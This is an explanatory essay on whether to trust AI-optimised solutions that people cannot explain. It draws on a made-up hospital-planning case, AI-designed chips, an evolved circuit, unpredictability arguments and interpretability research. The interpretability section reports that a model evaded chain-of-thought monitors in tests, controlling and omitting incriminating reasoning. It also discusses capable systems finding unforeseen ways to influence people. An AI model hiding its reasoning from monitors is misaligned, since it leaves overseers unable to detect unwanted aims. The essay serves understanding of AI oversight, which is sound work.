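# Trusting AI solutions that people cannot understand, and the risk to human wellbeing

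## The question and the terms it uses

An AI system can search through far more plans and designs than people can, and its users may not be able to explain the one that scores highest. Should they rely on it, and could it leave people worse off despite its high score? These questions belong to AI safety, the study of how to build AI systems that do not cause harm, but answering them also draws on older work in engineering, city planning and ethics.

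Suppose a city of two million people has nine hospitals and a fixed health budget. (The city and its figures are made up.) A company has offered the council a plan produced by its AI system, and the council must vote on it. The plan sets which departments each hospital has, where ambulances wait at each hour of the day and how staff move between sites. In a simulation built from the city's records, it gives residents a total of 4,100 more years of healthy life each year than the present arrangement, compared with 2,600 for the best plan from the city's own planners. The planners can read every line of the AI-made plan, but they cannot say why it does so well. It puts the stroke unit in a small hospital by the ring road and splits maternity care between two sites. None of the planners would have proposed either choice, but the predicted benefit falls whenever they reverse one of them.

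### What "optimal" means

The company's system is an optimiser, meaning that it searches among possible actions, plans or designs for one that scores highest on an objective. The objective is the measure its makers built or trained it to raise, here the predicted total of healthy years. Whether something is an optimiser depends on what goes on inside it, not on how useful its effects are. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything; the cap's designer did the searching. A neural network, a program that learns by adjusting many numerical weights, can be like the bottle cap. The training procedure searched for weights that did well on the objective, but the finished network may or may not run a search of its own when it is used.

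A constraint is a condition that every acceptable plan has to meet, such as staying within the budget, or a rule that no resident may live more than 40 minutes from an emergency department. Here *x* is a plan, *f*(*x*) is its score, and each constraint is written as *g*(*x*) ≤ 0. A plan that meets all the constraints is feasible. A feasible plan *x*\* is an optimum if *f*(*x*\*) ≥ *f*(*x*) for every feasible *x*, and a local optimum if the inequality holds for every feasible *x* within some distance of *x*\*.

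A local optimum can be much worse than other options. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd and Vandenberghe, uses the function *x*³ − 3*x* as an example. Here lower values are better, whereas the council wants the highest benefit. At *x* = 1 the value is −2 and no nearby point has a lower one, yet at *x* = −3 the value is −18, and it falls without limit as *x* decreases further. Boyd and Vandenberghe also prove that in convex problems, which are a large class, no feasible option is better than a local optimum. In these problems, any blend of two feasible options is feasible, and its value is no higher than the same blend of their two values. So if a better option existed far away, a small step towards it would already be an improvement, and the point where the search stopped could not have been a local optimum. Hospital planning is not convex, because a city cannot blend an open emergency department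 with a closed one.

No one can try all the options, either. *Planning and Providing Acute Stroke Care in England* (Allen, Pearn and colleagues, 2019) used an optimiser to choose which of England's 127 acute stroke units should become large specialist ones. With each unit either in or out, there are 2¹²⁷ combinations, roughly 17 followed by 37 zeros. A search of that many options returns the best one it visited. *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems* (Shu, 2026) distinguishes between that option, the best one the system could have reached with its method and budget, and the best one of all. To claim it had found the best of all, a company would need further proof, such as a bound showing that nothing outside the reachable region scores higher. Shu's preprint tests the idea only on small artificial problems, but the logical point does not depend on the tests. The distinction may not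 matter much to the council, because a plan can fall well short of the best possible and still beat every human plan, and be just as hard to explain.

More importantly, "optimal" always means optimal for a stated objective. Fränti, Mariescu-Istodor and colleagues (2023), in *Can we optimize locations of hospitals by minimizing the number of patients at risk?*, recomputed the best sites for Finland's 22 hospital units that can reopen a blocked heart artery, using the home areas of 17,346 people who had had a severe heart attack. With the present sites, the average journey takes 35.3 minutes, and 832 of these patients (5%) live 90 minutes or more from a unit. Minimising travel time reduced the average to 34.0 minutes and the number of distant patients to 488. Minimising the number of distant patients reduced that number to 135 but raised the average journey to 48.6 minutes. Each map was the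 best of those compared on the measure used to produce it, but not in any further sense.

Constraints also change the optimum. Allen and colleagues required every specialist unit to admit at least 600 stroke patients a year, then calculated what share of patients could live within 30 minutes of a unit. With the same patients and roads, the share was 82% if patients could cross any administrative border, 78% if they had to stay within one of five large regions, and 72% if they had to stay within one of 44 smaller areas.

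Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) that the hard part of public policy is deciding which options to consider, which constraints to impose and what to measure. They thought the search for the best option, which comes afterwards, was very likely less essential.

The council wants good hospitals. Healthy years in a simulation are a proxy for that, a measurable objective that stands in for what the designers care about. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), which proposes terms for AI systems that carry out research, distinguishes between how well a system searches for a high proxy score within its budget and how far that score is from true quality. The company's figure of 4,100 is evidence about the search, but it is evidence about the hospitals only to the extent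 that the simulation and the choice of healthy years as the measure are sound.

### What the planners do not understand

When the planners complain that they do not understand "it", they may mean the plan, the search that led to the plan, or the system that ran the search. People often treat these as the same thing, but explaining one may not explain the others.

In the stroke-unit study, people can understand how the program searches without understanding why its solution works. Allen and colleagues coded each candidate as a string of zeros and ones, with one digit per hospital. Their program typically held 10,000 strings at a time. In each round, it combined pairs of strings, changed some digits at random, and discarded any candidate if another was at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. It ran for 300 to 500 rounds. The code is public, and a patient reader can follow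 every step. But a health minister who did so would not learn why one particular set of 84 units serves patients better than another set that differs from it in ten places. If nobody can explain this, the result is an opaque solution, meaning that its users can see all of it but cannot say why it works.

A system can be opaque even when its solutions are easy to understand. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022) describes current training as trial and error, in which developers search for a model that does well on some objective without necessarily knowing how it produces its behaviour. Such a model might still propose a plan that any planner would understand at once, such as a second ambulance station on the far side of a bridge that jams every morning. It might also leave a complete log of the plans it tried and their scores, so that people could retrace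 the search without understanding the computation that proposed each plan. In the invented city, the model, the search and the plan are all obscure, but the council's difficulty starts with the plan, because that is what it would put into effect.

### How a high score can go with harm

Suppose now that the plan has two faults. First, it saves money by moving long-stay patients between sites whenever beds run short, so their families travel further and few patients see the same doctor twice. These effects don't change the score because the simulation counts only healthy years. Second, the plan closes the emergency department in a southern district of 60,000 people. That district loses 300 healthy years a year, the rest of the city gains 4,400, and the company reports a net gain of 4,100.

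In the case of the long-stay patients, the objective omits the travelling time that families mind, and designers who learn of this can add it. A similar addition would not help the southern district, because the objective already counts its residents' losses at full weight. They object to adding gains and losses together across residents, which lets some people lose so that others gain more.

The Finnish maps contain a real example of an omission. When Fränti and colleagues minimised the number of patients 90 minutes or more away, the program replaced several units in and around Helsinki, Lahti and Hämeenlinna with a single one in the small town of Mäntsälä. Those patients could all still reach it within 90 minutes, so the change made almost no difference to the objective, but average journey times rose from between 13 and 32 minutes to 46 minutes. The researchers remark that this does not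 make much sense, and they could see this because the whole result fits on a map.

There is no agreed standard for adding up different people's wellbeing. Whittlestone and Clarke expect people who put aggregate wellbeing first to make different choices about AI from people who put equality first, and they regard the disagreement as reasonable. Rittel and Webber doubted that a diverse society has any objective, non-partisan measure of aggregate welfare.

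### The argument

The worry about unexplained optima can now be set out in steps.

1. Capable optimisers will find solutions that people cannot follow.
2. People can then judge those solutions only by indirect checks, such as simulations, trials and the optimiser's past record.
3. The objectives that people give to optimisers omit some of the things they value and add up others across persons.
4. Strong optimisation exploits both facts: it gives up what does not count, and takes from some people wherever others gain more.
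5. So an unexplained optimum may harm people without anyone seeing it beforehand.

The opening claim is a prediction and could be wrong. The best solutions to important problems might be simple ones that people overlooked, or they might look strange for a year until people study them enough to understand them. Designers might also find that restricting the search to plans with a clear rationale lowers the score very little. In that case, opaque solutions would exist, but people would have little reason to use them.

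People who cannot follow a solution may still have more than indirect checks on it. If researchers could look inside the optimiser and find out what makes its plan work, step 2 would fail even if the written plan explained nothing. If they cannot, much depends on how strong the indirect checks are, and Rittel and Webber were pessimistic about this for public plans. They held that such a plan has neither an immediate nor a final test, because its consequences keep spreading through people's lives for an indefinite time.

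Little in step 3 is specific to AI. Rittel and Webber were writing about freeways and school curricula chosen by human planners, and every hospital plan drawn up by a committee has had an objective with gaps in it. The claim would be false of an objective whose designers had written down everything people value about the matter and could rank outcomes without weighing one person's loss against another's gain. Designers can also have the optimiser use several measures instead of one. Allen and colleagues scored each configuration on eight measures and kept all the Pareto optimal plans, meaning those for which no other plan did better on one measure without doing worse on another. Somebody still has to choose among these plans, so the weighing passes from the program to people who can answer for it, but things people value that none of the eight measures covers are still left out.

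Step 4 matters most because it distinguishes the AI case from ordinary bad planning. The word "exploits" does not imply intention. If moving patients about frees money that buys healthy years elsewhere, plans that do so score higher, and a search that examines enough plans will find and keep them. A human committee considers a few dozen options and may never come across such plans. But the step assumes that the score and the omitted goods diverge among the highest-scoring plans, which may not be true. If hospitals that save the most lives also tend to treat families well, and this holds even under the highest-scoring plans, a stronger search would improve both. A weaker search that stops at a modest improvement on current practice might also leave the omitted goods largely unaffected.

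Even if all four premises are granted, the conclusion is only that harm may go unseen, not how often it will. An opponent can also point out that people can notice that a plan hurts someone without understanding why the plan works. A table of gains and losses by district would have shown the council what happens in the south, even if the stroke unit by the ring road was still puzzling. The harm goes unnoticed only if nobody thinks to make that table, or if the simulation used to fill it in is wrong about the south.

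None of this yet amounts to a catastrophic risk. If one city adopts a bad hospital plan, people suffer, but neighbouring cities offer a comparison and a later council can change course. It cannot undo all the harm. Rittel and Webber call large public works effectively irreversible, and reopening a hospital does nothing for those who needed it while it was closed. The risk can become catastrophic only when the system has wide reach and its effects are hard to undo. If the same optimiser planned a whole country's hospitals, power supply and food distribution, the same fault could appear everywhere at once, leaving no unaffected region for comparison. Whittlestone and Clarke warn that if people fail to notice such faults until AI systems are integral to the running of society, correcting them may be very costly or even impossible. Because both conditions are necessary, a nationwide plan that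 a government could withdraw within a month, before it did lasting damage, would not qualify, and neither would an irreversible plan for a single city.

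## Solutions that work but cannot be explained

The argument above begins with the prediction that capable optimisers will find solutions people cannot follow, but "cannot" is ambiguous. If nobody has yet worked out why the stroke unit belongs by the ring road, the council can pay for a study and wait, but if no human ever could, waiting is pointless and the council has to decide on other evidence.

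### What makes a computation opaque

Most later work starts from a definition that the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave in 2009 while writing about computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of it that matters for knowledge. It is essentially opaque if the person, because of the kind of being they are, can never know all of those elements. A blog essay, *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, paraphrases opacity as being unable to survey or verify the steps from input to output, and adds that this inability may be practical or in principle.

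Opacity in this sense depends on the person and the time. The stroke-unit program is opaque to a minister who has never read it but fairly clear to the people who wrote it. Opacity also depends on the question being asked, because different elements matter for different questions. Someone checking that the program ran correctly needs to know its steps, but those steps do not explain why its solution works. An explanation can also leave out the steps, just as people can know why a kettle boils without following its individual molecules.

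Claus Beisbart, a philosopher at Bern, proposes a definition that suits solutions better. He calls a method opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. A list of the method's steps may not make it less opaque, because the steps may not explain the result. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that the usual accounts trace opacity to people's limits, such as a lack of technical skill. He argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from such limits. If he is right, a city could train its planners for years without reducing that kind of opacity.

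With these definitions, "people cannot explain it" can mean at least three things. A solution may be *not yet explained*, meaning that a person could follow the explanation but nobody has found it. It may be *explicable only at great length*, so that people can check any single step but not take in the whole, as with some machine-checked proofs in mathematics. A reader who checked one step a second for sixteen hours a day would check about 1.3 billion steps in sixty years, and a large computation can easily have more. Or it may be *beyond any human*, meaning that no person could grasp any adequate explanation, however long they had and however well others had prepared it. This last condition extends Humphreys's essential opacity to everybody.

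People who have tried and failed to explain a solution may be unable to tell whether it is merely unexplained or beyond human understanding, unless someone later finds a good explanation. Proving that it is beyond any human requires showing that no manageable explanation exists, which a record of failed attempts does not do. Claims that a solution is beyond human understanding therefore need much stronger evidence than they usually get.

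### The Princeton wireless chips

Wireless chips combine ordinary circuits with tiny structures, such as antennas, filters and signal splitters, whose shapes determine how they pass signals on. Designers usually choose a shape from known templates and adjust its dimensions. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (Karahan, Liu and colleagues, December 2024) presents a method that starts from the desired behaviour and searches for a shape that produces it, which engineers call inverse design. Kaushik Sengupta, a professor of electrical engineering at Princeton, led the team.

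*Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, a news summary of the paper, describes the procedure. The researchers represented each structure as a black-and-white picture, with 10 × 10 pixels for a square 200 micrometres across and 25 × 25 for one 500 micrometres across. They used conventional software to calculate how example structures scatter and radiate signals. For each size, they then trained a neural network to predict these properties from the picture, because full simulations are too slow to run for every candidate in a long search. Next they generated 4,000 random pictures and selected those whose predicted properties came closest to the target. They randomly changed the selected pictures to make 4,000 new ones, then repeated the process. The method produced a structure 300 micrometres across in about six minutes, compared with 21 days by traditional methods.

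A grid of 25 × 25 pixels allows 2⁶²⁵ pictures, or about 10¹⁸⁸, so no search covers more than a tiny fraction of them, and the templates cover even less. The group's earlier paper, *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023), points out that there is no reason to expect the best template-based design to be close to the best possible one.

The team had a foundry make some of the designs in a standard industrial process, according to MathWorks' *Can AI create better wireless chip designs than humans?*, a post by the company whose software the researchers used. The finished chips performed much as the networks had predicted. The 2023 paper gives measurements for one amplifier with an "arbitrary-looking" output structure. The amplifier worked across a very wide band, from 30 to 94 gigahertz, and delivered roughly 47 to 89 milliwatts at full power.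 Claims that such chips beat human designs come mostly from the team. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* summarises an article in which Sengupta compares one layout to a QR code. It also reports that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency, which other laboratories can measure.

Sengupta's remark that "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better" made the work famous. It appears in SciTechDaily's *AI's Strange Chip Designs Are Faster, Smarter, and Game-Changing* (2025), a reprint of Princeton's press release, and his other remarks there suggest what he meant. He explains that classical designers put circuits and structures together piece by piece so that the signal flows as they want. A designer who works this way can say what each piece is for, but nobody can say what each pixel is for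 in a pattern of several hundred that a search has adjusted all together.

Sengupta was not suggesting that the physics is mysterious, or that no human could ever understand the chips. The software that produced the training examples can also calculate how a signal moves through any finished structure, so a complete account of each chip is available as a very long calculation. The chips may only be unexplained so far, since *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* raises the possibility that engineers will discover new design principles by studying them.

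Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* states that it is unclear how the designs were produced. This confuses the search with the solution. The search is easy to describe, even though it uses an opaque trained network, but it is hard to explain why a given pattern works so well. The article makes a better point about ordinary wireless chips, which are also often too complex for a human to fully understand. The AI-designed chips add to a difficulty that engineers already had.

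Sengupta also warned that the method has "pitfalls that still require human designers to correct". The press release mentions faulty arrangements and elements that do not work. Live Science reports that many of the designs failed, but neither source gives a number, so the failure rate is unknown. Engineers can correct a chip design they do not understand because they can run the full simulation or test the chip on a bench, then compare the result with the specification. Some faults probably arise because the network only approximates the simulation. A search that keeps the designs the network rates highest will also tend to keep designs it overrates, and engineers can find these with a check that does not depend on the network.

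More such designs are coming. In August, Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) announced a grant of nearly $10 million for Sengupta's team to automate wireless chip design. Engineers who use the resulting designs will have an advantage over the hospital planners, because they can measure nearly everything they need from a chip before anyone depends on it.

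### An evolved circuit from 1996

In an older case, researchers went back to a strange design and tried to explain it. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex had used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a chip in which software sets each cell's function and connections. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the task, which was to tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock to time the signal, but Thompson provided only a 10 × 10 corner of the chip and no clock. Each cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds. The tones' periods are about 100,000 times longer, and many people thought the task was impossible.

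The algorithm worked with 50 configurations at a time, each a string of 1,800 bits. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of the tones, and scored it on the difference between the average output voltages. None of the random starting configurations could do the task at all. After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit did it without visible error.

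To find out which cells mattered, Thompson forced each in turn to give a constant output, and left it that way if performance did not suffer. Only 32 cells turned out to be needed. Some of these had no path to the output through the chip's wiring, yet the circuit performed worse when he held their outputs constant. One of them had a severe effect, even though its output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

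The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C that the chip had experienced during the experiment, centred on roughly 31 °C. At 43 °C, with a light bulb next to the chip, and at 23.5 °C, with the laboratory windows open, the output flickered briefly on one of the tones. The circuit had also adapted to one piece of silicon, although it did not stop working elsewhere. When Thompson loaded the configuration into a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 further generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also performed worse in later tests on a second, nominally identical chip.

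Thompson's paper gives a general reason why such designs are hard to explain. The full equations for every piece of metal and silicon would be unmanageable, so human engineers break a system into parts that they can understand separately, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at each higher level. Their designs are intelligible because the engineers had to understand them to build them. Thompson's algorithm measured only how well each circuit performed, so nothing kept its designs within those restrictions.

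Later analysis explained the unconnected cells, which lie on or next to the paths of signals whose timing is critical and slightly alter the delays. It did not explain how the circuit responded to the length of a pulse, since the researchers could detect no activity in it while the pulse lasted. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips behaved in the same way, and the cause seemed to be some subtle property of the silicon. But the analysis also established that each pulse returns the circuit to the same fixed state, so it is very unlikely to go wrong suddenly after months of normal running. That partial result may be more useful to an engineer deciding whether to install the circuit than a full account of the timing. The unconnected cells were also unexplained at first, and the remaining mystery is no reason to think that the timing is beyond human understanding.

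### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

Being unable to explain a solution is different from being unable to predict it. Anyone testing Thompson's circuit could predict its output for a 10-kilohertz tone without knowing why the circuit works. A chess commentator may fail to foresee a grandmaster's sacrifice but be able to explain it a minute later.

People often know more about what a stronger player will achieve than about which moves it will make. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes a definition of this from Arbital, a website about AI alignment, which calls it Vingean uncertainty after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. As a program becomes more intelligent, observers become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the outcome.

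If a spectator has a 50% chance of guessing each of a strong player's moves, and the guesses are independent, the chance of guessing all 40 moves of a game is 0.5⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. A win by a much stronger player is easier to predict, because many sequences of moves end in a win and the player can find one of them against most replies. Under chess's Elo rating system, a player rated *d* points above the opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91.

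To predict that a grandmaster will win, a spectator needs to know her goal and have evidence that she is good at the game being played. A grandmaster who is letting her daughter win will lose despite her skill, and a brilliant record at chess is little evidence of skill at bridge. The developers of Deep Blue and AlphaZero, two game-playing programs with superhuman performance, had both kinds of knowledge. Yampolskiy observes that they did not know what their programs would do on each turn, but they knew that the programs would try to win.

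If the company's system has a good record with hospital plans, the council can be somewhat confident that the system's next plan will also score well in the simulation, but not that the plan will be good for the hospitals.

People can recognise that something is competently designed without knowing its purpose. Arbital's example is a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. People could tell that skilled designers had made it and expect it to do something efficiently, but they wouldn't know what it was for or whether they would like what it did.

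### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims something stronger than Vingean uncertainty. He argues that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its final goals. His proof is short:

1. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.
2. Suppose that some person can accurately predict its decisions.
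3. That person can then make the same decisions.
4. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
5. This contradicts the definition, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

Line 4 of the proof is the weakest. A person with a copy of the system could predict what it will do by running the copy on the same inputs, without becoming any smarter, just as a player can copy a chess engine's moves without becoming a grandmaster. Yampolskiy could reply that the copy is making the prediction, but then the proof covers only unaided prediction, and developers have tools. A better reply is that when the system will act in the open world, nobody can give the copy the same inputs in advance, because they depend on events that have not happened yet.

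Even if every line is sound, the conclusion rules out only predicting every decision exactly. The journal version of *Unpredictability of AI* has the words "all actions" in its subtitle. An observer who was right about 999 decisions in every 1,000 would not contradict the conclusion. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance, and he compares this to physics, where people predict the result of a process without following its atoms. He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that the large-scale behaviour of computer models can be predictable even when their detailed course can be found only by running them.

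Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability means AI can never be completely safe. This does not follow from the proof, because some safety requirements concern a property that all permitted actions share. If the council must reject any plan that exceeds the budget, residents can be sure the adopted plan will stay within budget without knowing which plan it will be. His conclusion is more plausible for requirements that nobody can write down as such a rule.

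Predictions about outcomes can also be too coarse to be useful. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* argues that as a system becomes more capable, people must predict its goals or actions more precisely for it to be safe enough. A chess spectator only wants to know that the system will win. But people choosing a hospital plan need to know more than that it will raise the total of healthy years, because many plans would do that, including the one that closes the southern emergency department.

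### Options that people cannot imagine

A chess spectator can list every legal move and lacks only the skill to pick the best, but in other cases people cannot even list the options. Yampolskiy reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, has studied this problem, which it calls cognitive uncontainability. A system is cognitively uncontainable if people could not think of all the strategies open to it. In the strong form, the system can win by using facts that people do not know, with options that they could not have invented and would not understand even if they saw them in advance.

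According to the Arbital article that Yampolskiy quotes, a system that is less capable than people overall could still find solutions they cannot explain, if it searches a part of a rich domain that humans handle badly. Thompson's algorithm fits that description. It had no model of electronics, yet it found a use for effects that a digital designer would never have considered, because designers treat them as faults to keep out. It was not an example of the strong form, since researchers later understood much of what it had found.

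How far people can contain a system in this sense depends on the domain. Human psychology is complicated and only partly understood, and past discoveries about how to exploit it have often been surprising, so people should expect a capable system to find ways of influencing them that they had not considered. Chemistry is much better understood, so people need not worry that even a very clever agent will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Supporters of the strong claim also argue from history that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the strategies of the twentieth, although both were the same species. This is a reason to be less certain about what is impossible, but the council cannot learn from it which of its assumptions will fail.

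The form of a system's answers also matters. The company's plan consists of departments, ambulance positions and staff movements, so the planners know every kind of entry it can contain, even though they could never list all the combinations. If the council instead gave the system a budget and let it write to staff, hire contractors and change the hospitals' software, a list of forbidden actions would cover only what its drafters had thought of. The council could allow only the actions on an approved list, but it would lose any good options that nobody had imagined. Thompson could not have found his circuit if he had restricted his search to ordinary digital designs in this way.

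## What interpretability can show about a capable optimiser

Interpretability methods are ways of finding out what an AI system computes and why it produces its results. If these methods worked well enough, people would no longer have to depend on indirect checks. The company could show the council what its system had discovered about the city's hospitals, and the planners could check whether it was true.

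Researchers have tried reading what a model writes while it works, analysing the numbers inside it, and turning what it has learned into lessons for people. Most of the recent evidence comes from chess programs and from language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text.

### Reading the reasoning a model writes down

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, either a person or a second AI model, reads these steps alongside the task and the model's actions, and looks for mistaken assumptions or unwanted aims. The monitor gives its verdict in ordinary language, and nobody has to analyse the network's internal numbers. If the company's system worked this way, the planners might read that ambulances queue at the central hospital every evening and that a stroke unit by the ring road would shorten the queues.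 They could then go and check for the queues themselves.

A model's written reasoning is most informative to a monitor when the model could not do the task without it. A standard language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces each word, so it has to write out a long calculation in steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, measured this dependence in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing a part of its internal activity that it uses for reasoning in several steps. The model's scores on school mathematics problems then held up much better when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly.

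Shorter calculations may leave no trace in the text. The researchers also asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting. The model wrote only the sentence, but the researchers found the intermediate value, nine, and then the answer, seven, in its internal activity.

A model may also have some control over what it writes. In September, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can control its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, and in some tests it escaped detection. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes more detailed OpenAI documentation, which describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability at most output lengths.

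These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, so it may well be safer to use. But a monitor finding nothing wrong in Astra's reasoning is weaker evidence than it would be for Sol. OpenAI concluded that developers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

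Several of its researchers had co-written a 2025 paper describing the chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents, according to Gizmodo. Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which has added to the concern. This kind of network sends its activity through the same layers more than once, so it can do more computation before it writes anything. The AI safety experts quoted by Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could not read a model's reasoning steps at all. In June, Horvitz and West had warned more generally that people's understanding of AI systems is falling behind what the systems can do.

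### Reading the representations inside a model

Each layer of a network represents its input as a long list of numbers, or vector. Researchers often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, so that a vector further along that direction represents the concept more strongly. This assumption has worked surprisingly often, but methods that rely on it would miss concepts that a network stores in some other form.

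A probe tests for one chosen concept. Researchers record the network's vectors for many inputs, label each input by whether the concept applies, and fit a simple formula that predicts the label from the vector. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* used probes to recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero, even though the program had learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. An optimiser can therefore arrive at ideas that people already have. But a probe finds only concepts that researchers thought to look for, and it may find information that the network does not use.

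With sparse features, researchers do not need to choose concepts in advance. They train a second program to rebuild each vector from a few components, drawn from a large dictionary that the program also learns. The training is expensive, and someone must then work out what each component stands for, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Circuit tracing estimates how much each of these features contributed to later features and to the final output, producing a diagram of the computation for one input. A company could trace how its system came to prefer one site for the stroke unit and still not know whether the system had chosen the maternity sites in the same way.

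Gurnee and colleagues added a cheaper tool, the Jacobian lens. Write *h* for the vector at some layer, and *h*′ for the vector at the final layer, at the same place in the text or a later one. The matrix of derivatives ∂*h*′/∂*h*, called a Jacobian, gives the effect on *h*′ of a small change in *h*. The researchers averaged these matrices over many places in 1,000 pieces of text and obtained one matrix, *J*, for each layer. They then used *W*, the matrix with which the model itself turns final-layer vectors into word scores:

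word scores = *W* · norm(*J* *h*)

"Norm" is a rescaling step that the model normally applies before *W*. The output is a ranked list of words that the vector tends to make the model produce, immediately or later. Because *J* is an average over many texts, the list can include words that the model is ready to use but never writes in the current text.

One test used the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the list at the middle layers, although it was in neither the sentence nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component of the vectors with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 questions that each depended on an unstated intermediate fact. The swap produced the answer that matched the new fact in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and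 in 54% on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. This is better evidence than a probe can give, because the researchers changed the concept and the answer usually changed to match.

The lens misses most of the network's activity. The components it can identify account for at most 10% of the variation in the vectors at any layer, and for 6–7% of a typical concept's representation.

However, the readable part matters more than its size suggests, and those percentages do not measure shares of the reasoning. In one experiment, the model had to name something it had picked from a category. When researchers swapped only the readable part of one concept for that of another, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that when the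 team suppressed the readable part altogether, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

This is encouraging for monitoring, because deliberate planning is what monitors most need to detect. But Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that reading this part is enough. They found that well-practised operations can run without it, and harmful behaviour might become well practised too. The lists make little sense in roughly the first third of the layers, and some later ones are also unintelligible. Each entry is a single word or part of a word, and the list does not show how the entries relate. For the hospital plan, an engineer might see "stroke", "ambulance" and "queue" without learning how a unit's location and three ambulance positions work together. If the plan relies on a pattern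 that nobody has named, there may be no suitable word for the lens to display.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

A superhuman program may use concepts that have no name in any human language. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to people without putting them into words.

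They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one 75 Elo points stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position, AlphaZero's search produced a preferred line of play and several worse ones. The researchers then looked for a direction *v* in the network's vectors along which the preferred line scored at least as high as the worse lines at every step. In symbols, they minimised the sum of the absolute values of the entries of *v*, subject to

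*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every step *t*,

where *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the network's vectors after *t* moves of the preferred line and of a worse one. Keeping that sum small makes most entries of *v* zero, which helps to exclude irrelevant information. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans whose point is to avoid something.

Many directions found in this way represent familiar ideas or fit only one position. To select useful ones, the researchers trained an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for each concept, then tested it on new examples of the same concept. This step removed 97.6% of the directions. The researchers then checked whether each remaining direction was easier to reconstruct from positions in AlphaZero's games than from positions in human grandmasters' games, and dropped the 27.1% of remaining directions that were not.

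Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. Out of 12 puzzles, one player went from 0 correct answers to 5, another from 4 to 7 and a third from 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

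Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and four players could hardly support a stronger claim. A "correct" answer was the move AlphaZero preferred, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero. The players may also have learned only to look for more unusual moves. The researchers think this less likely with such experienced players, but they had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero moves. They did have a comparison group of AI pupils, who trained on random positions and improved much less.

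The study also cannot show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers selected concepts that a weaker player could pick up. Hospital planners would be harder to teach than chess players. A chess puzzle takes minutes or hours and a superhuman program can mark the answer, but a planner who adopts an unfamiliar idea about maternity care may wait years to find out whether it was good.

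### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

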